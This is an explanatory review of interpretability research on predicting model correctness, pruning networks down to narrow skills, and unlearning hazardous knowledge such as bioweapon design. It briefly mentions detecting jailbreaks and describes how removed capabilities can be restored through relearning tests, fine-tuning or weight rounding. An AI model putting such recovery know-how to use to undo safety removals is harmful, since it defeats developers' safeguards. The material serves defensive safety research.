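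The result of a check may be spread over many neurons, so the method looks for directions in the activations. If *h*<sub>1</sub> is the activation in the prompt being changed and *h*<sub>2</sub> is the activation in the other prompt, the new activation is

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>),

where *P* keeps only the component that lies along the chosen directions. Everything else about the first prompt stays the same. Training adjusts the directions until the swaps produce the expected answers as often as possible, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

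### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation uses the same swaps to judge whether an answer is likely to be correct. Suppose the researchers replace the dollar signs with pound signs and ask whether an item that costs £5 is between £7 and £9. They copy the result of the lower-limit check from this prompt into the familiar prompt about $12. If the model has worked out that £5 is too low, the answer to the familiar prompt should change to no. If it stays yes, the model probably didn't do the check properly, so its answer about the £5 item is more likely to be wrong.

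A single swap could fail because of some peculiarity of the familiar prompt, so the method repeats it with *k* different ones. The score is the fraction that give the expected answer:

score = (number of expected answers) / *k*.

In terms of probability, this estimates how strongly the copied result *V* determines the answer *Y*, averaged over everything else in the prompt, *B*:

P(*Y* | *V*) = average over *B* of P(*Y* | *V*, *B*).

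The researchers compared this method with two common ones. The first measures the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. The second trains a probe to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, using activations chosen without regard to their role in the task.

### Results on changed questions

Huang and colleagues tested five tasks and changed each one in two ways. Besides prices, the tasks were indirect object identification, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Counterfactual simulation had the best AUROC in 8 of the 10 changed settings, and on average it improved on earlier methods by 13.84%. Here the AUROC is the probability that a method gives a right answer a higher score than a wrong one. Six of the settings were:

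| Task | Change | Counterfactual simulation | Best confidence score | Best ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | New currency sign | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Indirect objects | Chinese names | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Cities | Prompt in another language | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Cities | Examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Exam questions | Distracting extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
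| Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Counterfactual simulation's main advantage is that its score drops less than an ordinary probe's when the questions change. On familiar price questions, the probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.91. When the questions used a new currency sign, the probe fell to 0.63 and counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.86.

The same pattern appears more gradually in the city task. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country, and the researchers varied the country. With examples from Vietnam, the model named the right country 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the best confidence score fell to 0.74, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

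Results were weaker on the exam questions, which come from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. The researchers think the results were weaker because questions about law and algebra share little except their multiple-choice format. The only intermediate result they could use was the position of the chosen option, and a model can select a wrong option as clearly as a right one. Counterfactual simulation works best when researchers know most of the steps that lead to an answer.

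The tests are also limited to inputs for which the correct method stays the same, because the researchers deliberately changed only details that should not matter, such as the currency sign or the wording. The experiments don't cover unfamiliar inputs that need a new intermediate result.

### Extending the method to computer programs

The method has since had a more mixed result on a task with less obvious steps. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct. The models did this poorly, with accuracy between 57% and 74% when working and faulty programs were weighted equally.

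The researchers searched for directions that control this yes-or-no verdict, then tried to predict which verdicts were right. They fitted each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on programs in another. Besides counterfactual simulation, they used a second method from Huang and colleagues called value probing. It reads the verdict from the same directions without swapping anything, and treats a clear reading as a sign that the verdict is right. The average AUROCs were:

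| Predictor | Qwen, same language | Qwen, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen, value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by a statistically significant average of 0.04. The choice of directions mattered, since random sets of six scored only 0.48 to 0.61 on new languages. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

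The advantage also didn't carry over reliably to new kinds of programming problem. When Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors on competition-style puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor for Qwen scored slightly below 0.5. With the training and test tasks swapped, the causal methods did about as well as confidence.

Even the success with Qwen came mostly from recognising problems on which its verdicts are unreliable. When the researchers compared verdicts on different programs for the same problem in a new language, the ordinary probe and both causal methods scored about 0.62. These methods could help a developer decide which problems need proper testing, but they help little in choosing among several programs for the same problem.

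### Whether a predictive pattern has to be a cause

The two original studies disagree less than they seem to, because they predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a network follows, using patterns they observed across many networks, while Huang and colleagues predict whether one model's answers are correct, using intermediate results that help produce them.

A pattern can predict a rule across networks as long as the two tend to develop together. Li and colleagues compare this with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers although neither causes the other. They also point out that interventions can mislead. Editing a gene can activate a protein that suppresses tumours, so the cells that survive the experiment may be the ones in which that protein was already defective. Ablating part of a network could have similar side effects.

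Predicting correctness within one model is different because the inputs change while the model stays the same. A probe may learn an association that holds only for familiar inputs. An intermediate result is more likely to stay informative on unfamiliar inputs if the model uses it to produce the answer. This probably explains why causal methods did better in most of Huang and colleagues' tests, although the gpt-oss results show that the advantage isn't guaranteed.

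A direction can control a model's verdict without containing any information about whether the verdict is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the chosen directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, yet those directions predicted correctness no better than random ones. In two earlier layers, the swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, but the directions were better predictors. Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers of Llama that strongly affected the answer but were weak predictors of its correctness. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

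*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that the information a probe reads can also differ from the information that drives behaviour. Removing the whole direction used by a probe changed the model's behaviour on 18% of statements. Ablating the 16 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with that direction changed it on 7%, while ablating 16 features chosen for both alignment and influence on the output changed it on 12%.

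Unfamiliar inputs can also help researchers decide what a pattern means. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the translation masculine might detect either doctors or men. No experiment on similar text could show which, but a sentence about a female doctor could. *Position* (2026) recommends tests of this kind, in which researchers break the competing shortcuts but leave the proposed mechanism intact.

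Causal evidence currently seems the safer starting point for someone who has to rely on a single model, because the best results under changed inputs come from it. But it should count as evidence about unfamiliar inputs only after it has been tested on such inputs.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Both studies depended on people who already had a good idea of the subtasks. Li and colleagues knew the nesting rule and looked for heads that track it, while Huang and colleagues took their intermediate results from earlier research. A person would have to supply similar ideas for each new task, which is hard when nobody knows how a model does the task.

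Behaviour can also be predicted without a hypothesis about the subtasks. In the bracket experiment, general attention statistics, including the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, although they did not measure nesting. But a predictor built from these statistics must first be trained on networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar strings is already known. Similarly, ordinary correctness probes need examples of wrong answers, whereas counterfactual simulation can work from right ones alone. A correct hypothesis about the subtasks can therefore replace some of the labelled examples, which are often scarce for unfamiliar inputs.

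Another option is to train a model to find the useful concepts. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train one network to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another to answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. Their system can detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and secret hints.

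Nobody can train hundreds of versions of a large language model just to learn which patterns predict its behaviour, but evidence from small models might help if the same patterns recur in large ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with nine random starting points for each size. These heads typically appeared after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied much more than their timing. Researchers would therefore have to identify a head by what it does, as Li and colleagues did, rather than by its position.

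The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competition that cites both of the original studies, is now testing prediction on much stronger models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will still be right after a specified kind of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports early results for one model with 8 billion parameters. A simple probe was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Entrants may use token probabilities as well as activations, so winning may not require understanding the model's mechanism. The competition workshop is scheduled for 11 December 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability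 Challenge* page.

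## Cutting a network down to one skill

One hope behind the 2024 proposal was that knowing how a model divides its work would show which capabilities developers can remove without harming others. An extreme version is to keep one skill and remove everything else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud and colleagues give two reasons for wanting such models. They would be cheaper to run, since a model used only for coding doesn't need facts about Roman history. They might also be safer, because they would have fewer dangerous capabilities and might be easier to understand.

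A developer could train a model from scratch on just one skill, or train a general model and cut it down. The paper describes an obstacle to each.

### Combining parity subtasks

Most of the experiments use compositional multitask sparse parity, the extended parity task in which several control bits can be on at once and the answer is the parity of all the task bits they select. No two subtasks share a task bit. An input is atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are.

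A composite answer is also the parity of the separate atomic answers. If four subtasks are active and their answers are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the composite answer is 1 because an odd number of them are 1. A network can therefore solve the atomic subtasks first and then combine the results.

Michaud and colleagues used four control bits and 64 task bits, with four task bits per subtask. When all four control bits are on, the answer depends on 16 bits. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on two kinds of data:

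| Training data | Networks that learned the four-way combination |
|---|---|
| The four atomic subtasks and their combination, in equal shares | 27 of 40 |
| The combination alone | 0 of 40 |

The successful networks typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, while the others still failed after two billion. A lack of relevant data doesn't explain the failures, since composite inputs made up only a fifth of the mixed data.

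### Why the simple subtasks help

Learning a 16-bit parity directly is hard because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant bits can still do no better than guess, since the last bit can flip the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. With atomic inputs in the data, the network can find each set of four separately, and then it only has to compute the parity of the four results.

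Minniti and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this kind of effect. The time *T* that a network takes to learn a computation is roughly

*T* ∝ κ / *p*,

where *p* is the share of examples that require the computation and κ is how hard it is to learn, given what the network can already do. Adding the atomic subtasks reduces *p* for the combination from 1 to 0.2, which would make learning five times slower if nothing else changed. But it also reduces κ, and evidently by much more.

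If networks do solve the atomic subtasks in one layer and combine them in the next, a second hidden layer should help, and it did. With one hidden layer, 19 of 40 networks learned the combination, and they took much longer than with two. Widening that layer until the network had as many weights as the two-layer version didn't help, with 16 of 40 succeeding. But even the one-layer networks learned faster than networks trained on the combination alone, although they have no later hidden layer to combine the results. So the atomic subtasks must also help in some other way. Michaud and colleagues note this but don't explain it.

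If real skills depend on simpler ones like this, training only on examples of the skill you want may be very inefficient, which could partly explain why the best models in most narrow fields are general ones. The researchers call their task "fairly contrived", though, and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text. The result also doesn't show that a narrow model needs broad data of every kind, because the extra data that helped were the components of the target skill. A curriculum of those components might be enough.

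*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports some similar evidence from language models. In one experiment, researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning but left out every problem that used one particular way of passing on intermediate results. The model then did worse on new three- and four-step problems that needed that method. Adding back problems that used it largely restored performance, and shorter problems helped more than longer ones. The model had to practise combining the components as well as know each one separately. The transformers that could recall isolated facts but not combine them had a similar problem.

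### Removing one family of subtasks

The alternative is to train a network broadly and then prune it, which means removing parts permanently. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks, each made up of three atomic subtasks and their combination. The families had no task bits in common, so nothing in the data required a network to share parts between them. The researchers aimed to keep the first family's combination and remove the second's.

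They gave each neuron *g* an ablation score, based on examples of the skill to be kept:

*s*<sub>g</sub> = | average of [*L*(θ) − *L*(θ without *g*)] |.

Here *L* is the loss and θ stands for the network's weights. If ablating a neuron raises the average loss from 0.1 to 0.4, its score is 0.3. Greedy pruning removes neurons in order of score, lowest first. This is simple, but it can go wrong when two neurons do the same job. Both may score 0, because removing either one alone doesn't raise the loss, and the procedure may then remove both.

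Accuracy on the first combination fell quickly as the researchers pruned neurons. They then trained the pruned networks on that combination for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn it from scratch, so if accuracy recovered, part of the mechanism must have survived. A relearning test applies the same reasoning to the unwanted skill by measuring how much of it returns with further training.

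They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to recover 98% accuracy on the first combination. A little training then also restored some performance on the second combination in many networks, but not in others. How entangled the skills were depended strongly on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights. Some neurons had high ablation scores for subtasks in both families, as the parity neurons would in the hand-built shared network. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the data or the architecture whether two skills could be separated, and would have to examine the particular network.

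### A penalty that empties whole neurons

Michaud and colleagues then tried to make the networks easier to prune. They trained them further on the first combination alone, with a group-sparsity penalty known as the group lasso:

*R*(θ) = Σ<sub>g</sub> √(Σ<sub>i in g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>).

The group lasso penalty, *R*, is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors, where each vector contains all of one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Training minimises *L* + λ*R*, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If two neurons have weight vectors of length 5 and 0, the penalty is 5. If the same total of squared weights is split equally between them, each vector has a length of about 3.5 and the penalty is about 7.1. An ordinary penalty on squared weights would be 25 in both cases. The group lasso therefore favours concentrating the weights in a few neurons and pushing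 the weights of the others towards zero.

After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune more neurons without losing the first combination. They could no longer recover the second, even with light pruning, so the training itself had probably erased it rather than moved it into neurons that were then pruned. This result is good enough for making a narrow model, but it is weaker evidence of how the original network was organised, because the penalty changes the organisation.

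### Narrowing a language model to Python

Pruning also worked well on handwritten digits. Michaud and colleagues started with a network with two layers of 1,200 neurons and made smaller ones that only had to recognise even digits. They compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Pruning reached 97% accuracy with fewer examples than the other two methods, and only pruning consistently reached that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

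Their language model was Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and the skill to keep was predicting the next token in Python files. Ablating every part of this model separately would take too long, so they estimated the effect from gradients:

*ŝ*<sub>g</sub> = | Σ<sub>i in g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub> × ∂*L*/∂θ<sub>i</sub> |.

One set of gradients is enough to calculate this attribution score for every part. The researchers pruned MLP neurons and dimensions of the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

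The loss on Python rose quickly even with light pruning, but further training on Python brought it back down. Training with the group lasso before pruning reduced the damage, but pruning straight away and then retraining seemed more efficient. For a given size and amount of training data, the pruned models were substantially better than models trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. This comparison doesn't count the training of Llama-3.2-1B itself, so it applies to someone who already has a general model.

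### Random pruning does as well

In one comparison, Michaud and colleagues found that recovery training surprisingly removed the advantage of targeted pruning over random pruning. They removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions, choosing them either by attribution scores or at random. The model pruned by attribution scores started out better and needed 5,365 steps of recovery training to match the original model's loss of about 1.3. At the same step, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

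The researchers connect this with the entanglement in their parity networks. The features that matter for Python don't seem to be concentrated in a particular set of neurons, or at least not in one that the researchers can identify with their scores.

That qualification matters because some of the scores were inaccurate. On one batch of Python files, their correlation with the effects of real ablations, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions. Targeted pruning of the residual stream was therefore not much different from random pruning to begin with.

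The neuron scores were better, but the researchers calculated them on the full network, before pruning. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much similar scores change as a Llama model shrinks. With 10% of the parts removed, the new ranking of the remaining parts had a correlation of 0.95 to 0.98 with the old one. With 50% removed, the correlation was 0.69 to 0.77. The most and least important parts changed rank least. A ranking made before pruning is therefore somewhat out of date once half the model is gone, but still useful.

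Recovery training may also have hidden a real difference between targeted and random pruning. Thousands of training steps on Python could rebuild the skill in the remaining parts, wherever it was before. The loss immediately after pruning is better evidence about location, and targeted pruning did better on that measure. Redundancy in the network could also have helped hide the difference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Randomness in LLM Pruning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that random pruning is a strong baseline for language models in general, especially when few parts are removed.

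Python scores alone are also not enough to find neurons that specialise in Python. A neuron that helps with all text will score high on Python, and a neuron with a low score may be unimportant for everything. Finding specialised neurons requires scores on other kinds of text as well. The random-pruning result is good evidence that it matters little which parts are pruned if enough retraining follows, but weak evidence that the skill is spread out.

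### Specialised parts in mixture-of-experts models

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, compared neurons' scores between subjects in six mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few experts. For each kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to the output. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% for random sets of neurons.

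These models therefore have specialised neurons, but many sit in experts that also serve other subjects, so looking only at whole experts could miss them. The specialisation also depends partly on the format of the task. Multiple-choice questions and free-form text on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons.

Whole experts can be specialised enough to make targeted pruning work. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, removed half the 256 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. They chose the experts for each subject from 25 examples and did no retraining. The average score on eight tests depended heavily on how they chose:

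| Experts kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 67.2 |
| Half, by the size of their effect on the activations | 66.6 |
| Half, by the weight the model gives them | 56.5 |
| Half, by how often the model uses them | 31.6 |
| Half, at random | 17.4 |

Without recovery training, targeted pruning worked far better than random pruning, and a good score worked far better than a crude one. This makes it more plausible that poor scores contributed to the Llama result. But Llama-3.2-1B has no separate experts and uses all its neurons on every token, so its skills may be more spread out.

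Even in DeepSeek-R1, most experts serve many subjects. According to *PreMoE* (2025), different subjects share 80% to 86% of their 128 most useful experts, 28% to 42% of their top 16, and only 4% to 16% of their top two. A model cut down to one subject would therefore need mostly the same experts as a model cut down to another.

### What a narrowed model forgets

A pruned model that is good at Python is smaller, but it isn't necessarily limited to Python. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned language models only on Python, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the models might have kept much of their other knowledge.

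Dong and colleagues ran this kind of test on DeepSeek-R1. The table gives percentage scores for the full model and for versions with the best half of the experts for one subject:

| Test | Full model | Kept for mathematics | Kept for coding | Kept for science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77 | 79 | 38 | 65 |
| Programming | 63 | 46 | 61 | 54 |
| Graduate-level science | 71 | 47 | 40 | 70 |
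| Medical licensing exam | 93 | 46 | 42 | 76 |
| Operating-system tasks | 41 | 3 | 16 | 4 |

Each version performed almost as well as before on its own subject and much worse on others, though it usually kept some ability there. The losses suggest which subjects are closely related. The science version did much better at medicine than the other two, and the coding version did best at operating-system tasks.

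Removing only the specialised experts had a much smaller effect. When Dong and colleagues removed the experts that were among the top 128 for coding but not for mathematics or science, the programming score fell from 63% to 56%, and scores on the other two subjects rose slightly. Only programming suffered, but the model could still do it, so these experts contain only a small part of the skill.

Low scores also don't prove that a model has lost knowledge. Salim and colleagues found that pruning damages the ability to follow instructions before it damages knowledge or reasoning. Removing 30% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41. They think many apparent losses of subject knowledge are failures to answer coherently. In their experiments, examples from the target subject were best for deciding what to prune, but general instructions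 were best for recovery training. A narrowed model might therefore regain some of its other abilities once it can follow instructions again, so a relearning test is more informative than a score taken right after pruning.

More closely related skills are harder to separate. In *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025) made versions of CodeLlama-13B for four programming languages. They removed half the individual weights, choosing those with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. The Python version solved 61% of Python problems, down from 71%, and 55% of Java problems, down from 68%. Each version did best in its own language, but beat the next best by only 1 to 4 percentage points. Puccioni and colleagues describe this as strong language specificity, which seems too generous.

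Pruning can also be used to save memory without trying to remove capabilities. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a user specify a language, a subject and a type of task, such as summarising Korean legal documents. The method removes a neuron only if it is unimportant for all three, so it keeps a neuron that matters for Korean even if that neuron has nothing to do with law. It also deliberately preserves general ability. In three such cases, Llama3-8B kept 83% to 94% of its performance after a quarter of its parameters were removed, without retraining.

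### Building the division in during training

Developers can also train a model to be easy to divide. Gradient routing does this by confining what the model learns from chosen data to chosen parts of the model. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a model to be easy to divide without choosing in advance which subjects to separate. Their model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. During training, it had to pick the experts for all the tokens in a document from the same limited pool, while different documents could use different pools. Because a document usually stays on one subject, experts for the same subject came to work together.

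Keeping only the best 32 experts for a subject lowered EMO's accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 for a standard model trained on the same data. With 16 experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Keeping random experts worked badly, so the chosen subsets were specialised. The standard model's experts had specialised in features of language such as prepositions, while EMO's had specialised in subjects such as health or politics. The full EMO model was about as good as the standard one, although slightly worse on some tests, including school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%).

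Wang and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn this modularity in training and that selecting experts afterwards can't recover it, though their results suggest that a model can learn it late in training. They took a standard model trained on a trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during a final 50 billion. Cutting this model to 32 experts reduced its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 42.3% to 38.8%, while EMO's fell from 42.8% to 41.4%. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off such a model's experts for a risky subject, such as biomedical knowledge, but leave this for future work.

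## Removing hazardous knowledge from language models

A developer worried about misuse usually wants a model that keeps every ability except a dangerous one. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen capability or body of knowledge. It matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and train them further, and the developer can't recall the copies.

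### Where two paths fork

*A starting point for making sense of task structure* describes learning as a path. The paths to designing vaccines and bioweapons are almost certainly very similar, with a fork near the end. A developer can move the model back along the bioweapons path to the fork, but each step further back also removes something the model needs to design vaccines. Other abilities would suffer too, starting with those closest to bioweapon design.

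Suppose a model needed ten lessons to learn weapon design, and the first eight were also needed for vaccine design. A developer who wanted to keep vaccine design could remove only the last two, and someone could restore weapon design by reteaching just those two. If the tasks shared only the first three lessons, the developer could remove the other seven. The more two tasks share, the less thoroughly a developer can remove one while keeping the other.

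One possible exception is a model that has learned how to learn about the world efficiently, such as one that can make research advances. It might rediscover how to design bioweapons on the fly, and a developer might be unable to prevent this without also removing the model's general reasoning.

### Measuring how much is gone

Unlearning can be more or less thorough. In the weakest case, the model still has the knowledge, and the right prompt can bring it out. In the most thorough case, the developer has reset all the model's weights. The 2024 proposal is to measure thoroughness with a relearning test, which counts how many steps of fine-tuning it takes to restore the capability.

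The number of training steps a model needs to relearn a capability means little by itself, because enough training can teach the capability to a model that never had it. The natural comparison is the number needed by a model trained without the relevant data. Slow relearning is good evidence of removal only if the model otherwise works well, since a badly damaged model might learn everything slowly.

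Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used a version of the test that separates surviving knowledge from new learning. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of which sports certain athletes play, then retrained it on half of those facts and tested it on the other half. Learning one athlete's sport doesn't help much in guessing another's, so an improvement on the second half suggests that the model still contained those facts.

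Some incomplete removals can be detected without any retraining. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about geography, and both refused all 159 test questions. But when asked about candidate answers one at a time, the models favoured the right answer in 91% of the cases where it was among the candidates, compared with 96% for the original model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small model supplied the candidates, and over all 159 questions the small model's most frequent suggestion was right slightly more often than the refusing models' choices.

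The result can also depend on how precisely a computer stores the weights. Developers often train with 32-bit numbers and release 16-bit ones, and rounding can erase small changes. After one very gentle retraining, 82% of the programming ability that Proud and Fram had recovered disappeared when they tested the model in 16 bits. Larger changes survived almost completely, so rounding does not reliably prevent recovery. Developers should still run their tests on the version they intend to release.

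There are three main approaches to removal, and they differ in what the developer has to identify:

| Approach | When the developer acts | What the developer has to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Find the responsible parts and edit them | After training | The model's own division of its work |
| Force the knowledge into chosen parts, then delete them | Mostly during training | Some of the hazardous text |
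| Leave the material out | Before or during training | Nearly all of the hazardous text |

### Editing the parts that look up facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the place where a model stores a fact often isn't the best place to change it. They studied causal tracing, the method of swapping activations between prompts that Wang and colleagues used on two-step questions. Earlier researchers had often checked such results by editing the part they had found and seeing the model's behaviour change. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well or better.

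Guo and colleagues think causal tracing finds the wrong parts of a model to edit for removing knowledge. On their account, a model retrieves a fact in two stages. Some MLP layers look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the activations. Other parts then extract that information and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the parts that do the extraction. Editing those can block the usual answer but leave the fact retrievable in other ways.

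They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using facts about which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 of the athletes, while also training on other facts and ordinary text to limit the damage. For comparison, they edited about the same number of weights in parts chosen by causal tracing.

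Retraining on half the athletes recovered up to 63% of the removed information about the others after the causal-tracing edits, but only about 20% after the lookup edits. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, which were not used in the editing. In models edited by causal tracing, probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

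Damage to related facts was also slightly lower. On a second, more varied set of facts, models with other edits were a little more likely to give the new answer to similar questions that those edits should not have affected.

This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help, because the advantage doesn't come from editing more weights. But the relearning test was informative for only one of the tasks. On the varied facts, no version of the models relearned anything. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, the test was too easy because a model could guess the second half of the answers from the first. Also, a few dozen facts about athletes are much simpler than the ability to design something.

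### From single facts to skills

Later methods for finding the responsible parts have not given a clear advantage. Proud and Fram tested four, including the parameter decomposition that had let researchers edit a small model's emoticons. They used parameter decomposition to try to remove 34 facts from the same 67-million-parameter model, with six settings. Weak edits left the facts intact, and stronger ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text. The method sometimes selected the same subcomponents for different facts.

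The targeted version did somewhat better on facts about film directors in Qwen3-1.7B. Deleting the chosen subcomponents lowered accuracy from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed recall of other film facts, and it was more selective than deleting random ones. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a model's activations on unwanted material without first locating the knowledge, lowered accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The researchers did not check RMU's side effects after a drop that large, so it may have caused much more damage.

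In a third test, edits guided by a model's features resisted relearning, but so did several edits to randomly chosen features. The resistance may therefore have come from the type of edit rather than its location. None of the four methods was the one Guo and colleagues used to find lookup layers, so these results don't overturn theirs. But they do suggest that researchers can't always safely delete a part they can recognise.

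Proud and Fram also tried to remove a whole skill, programming in Perl, from Qwen3-8B. They wanted the success rates for two related languages, Python and Bash, to fall by less than 10 percentage points each. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left very few points at which to stop training. In three of five further runs, the success rate for Bash fell too far before the rate for Perl had fallen enough. They then added Bash to the material the model had to preserve, but in all five new runs the Bash rate still fell too far first.

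Editing a single layer spared the other languages, but the model regained at least half of its lost Perl performance from eight training examples. A forked path would produce this trade-off between shallow removal, which is easy to undo, and deep removal, which harms related skills. But an imprecise editing method would produce it too, even if Perl and Bash relied on separate parts of the model, so the experiment can't show where the fork lies.

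### Choosing where the knowledge goes

Developers can decide in advance where a model stores knowledge, instead of having to find it afterward. In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some gradients depending on the example, so that chosen data update only chosen parts of the model. The developer then deletes those parts.

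In their first language-model test of removal, the unwanted material was any children's story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, routed the unwanted stories to those neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. When only some of the unwanted stories had labels, this worked better than filtering out the labelled ones.

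Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once a part begins to specialise in a subject, similar examples tend to use and train the same part, even without labels. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the activations. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, also came to align with that dimension.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method in work led from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. If the gradient for an unwanted example is (*g*<sub>reserved</sub>, *g*<sub>rest</sub>), training uses (*g*<sub>reserved</sub>, 0) instead. The rules for the three kinds of text are:

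| Training text | Parts active during prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved parts only |
| Labelled as harmless | All except the reserved parts | All except the reserved parts |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The rule for harmless text teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved parts, so deleting them later does less damage.

The researchers measured how much unwanted knowledge leaks into the other parts by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked. Larger models leaked less, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

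Their more realistic test was to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an ordinary model's performance on biology:

| How the researchers removed biology | Fine-tuning steps |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 |
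| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |

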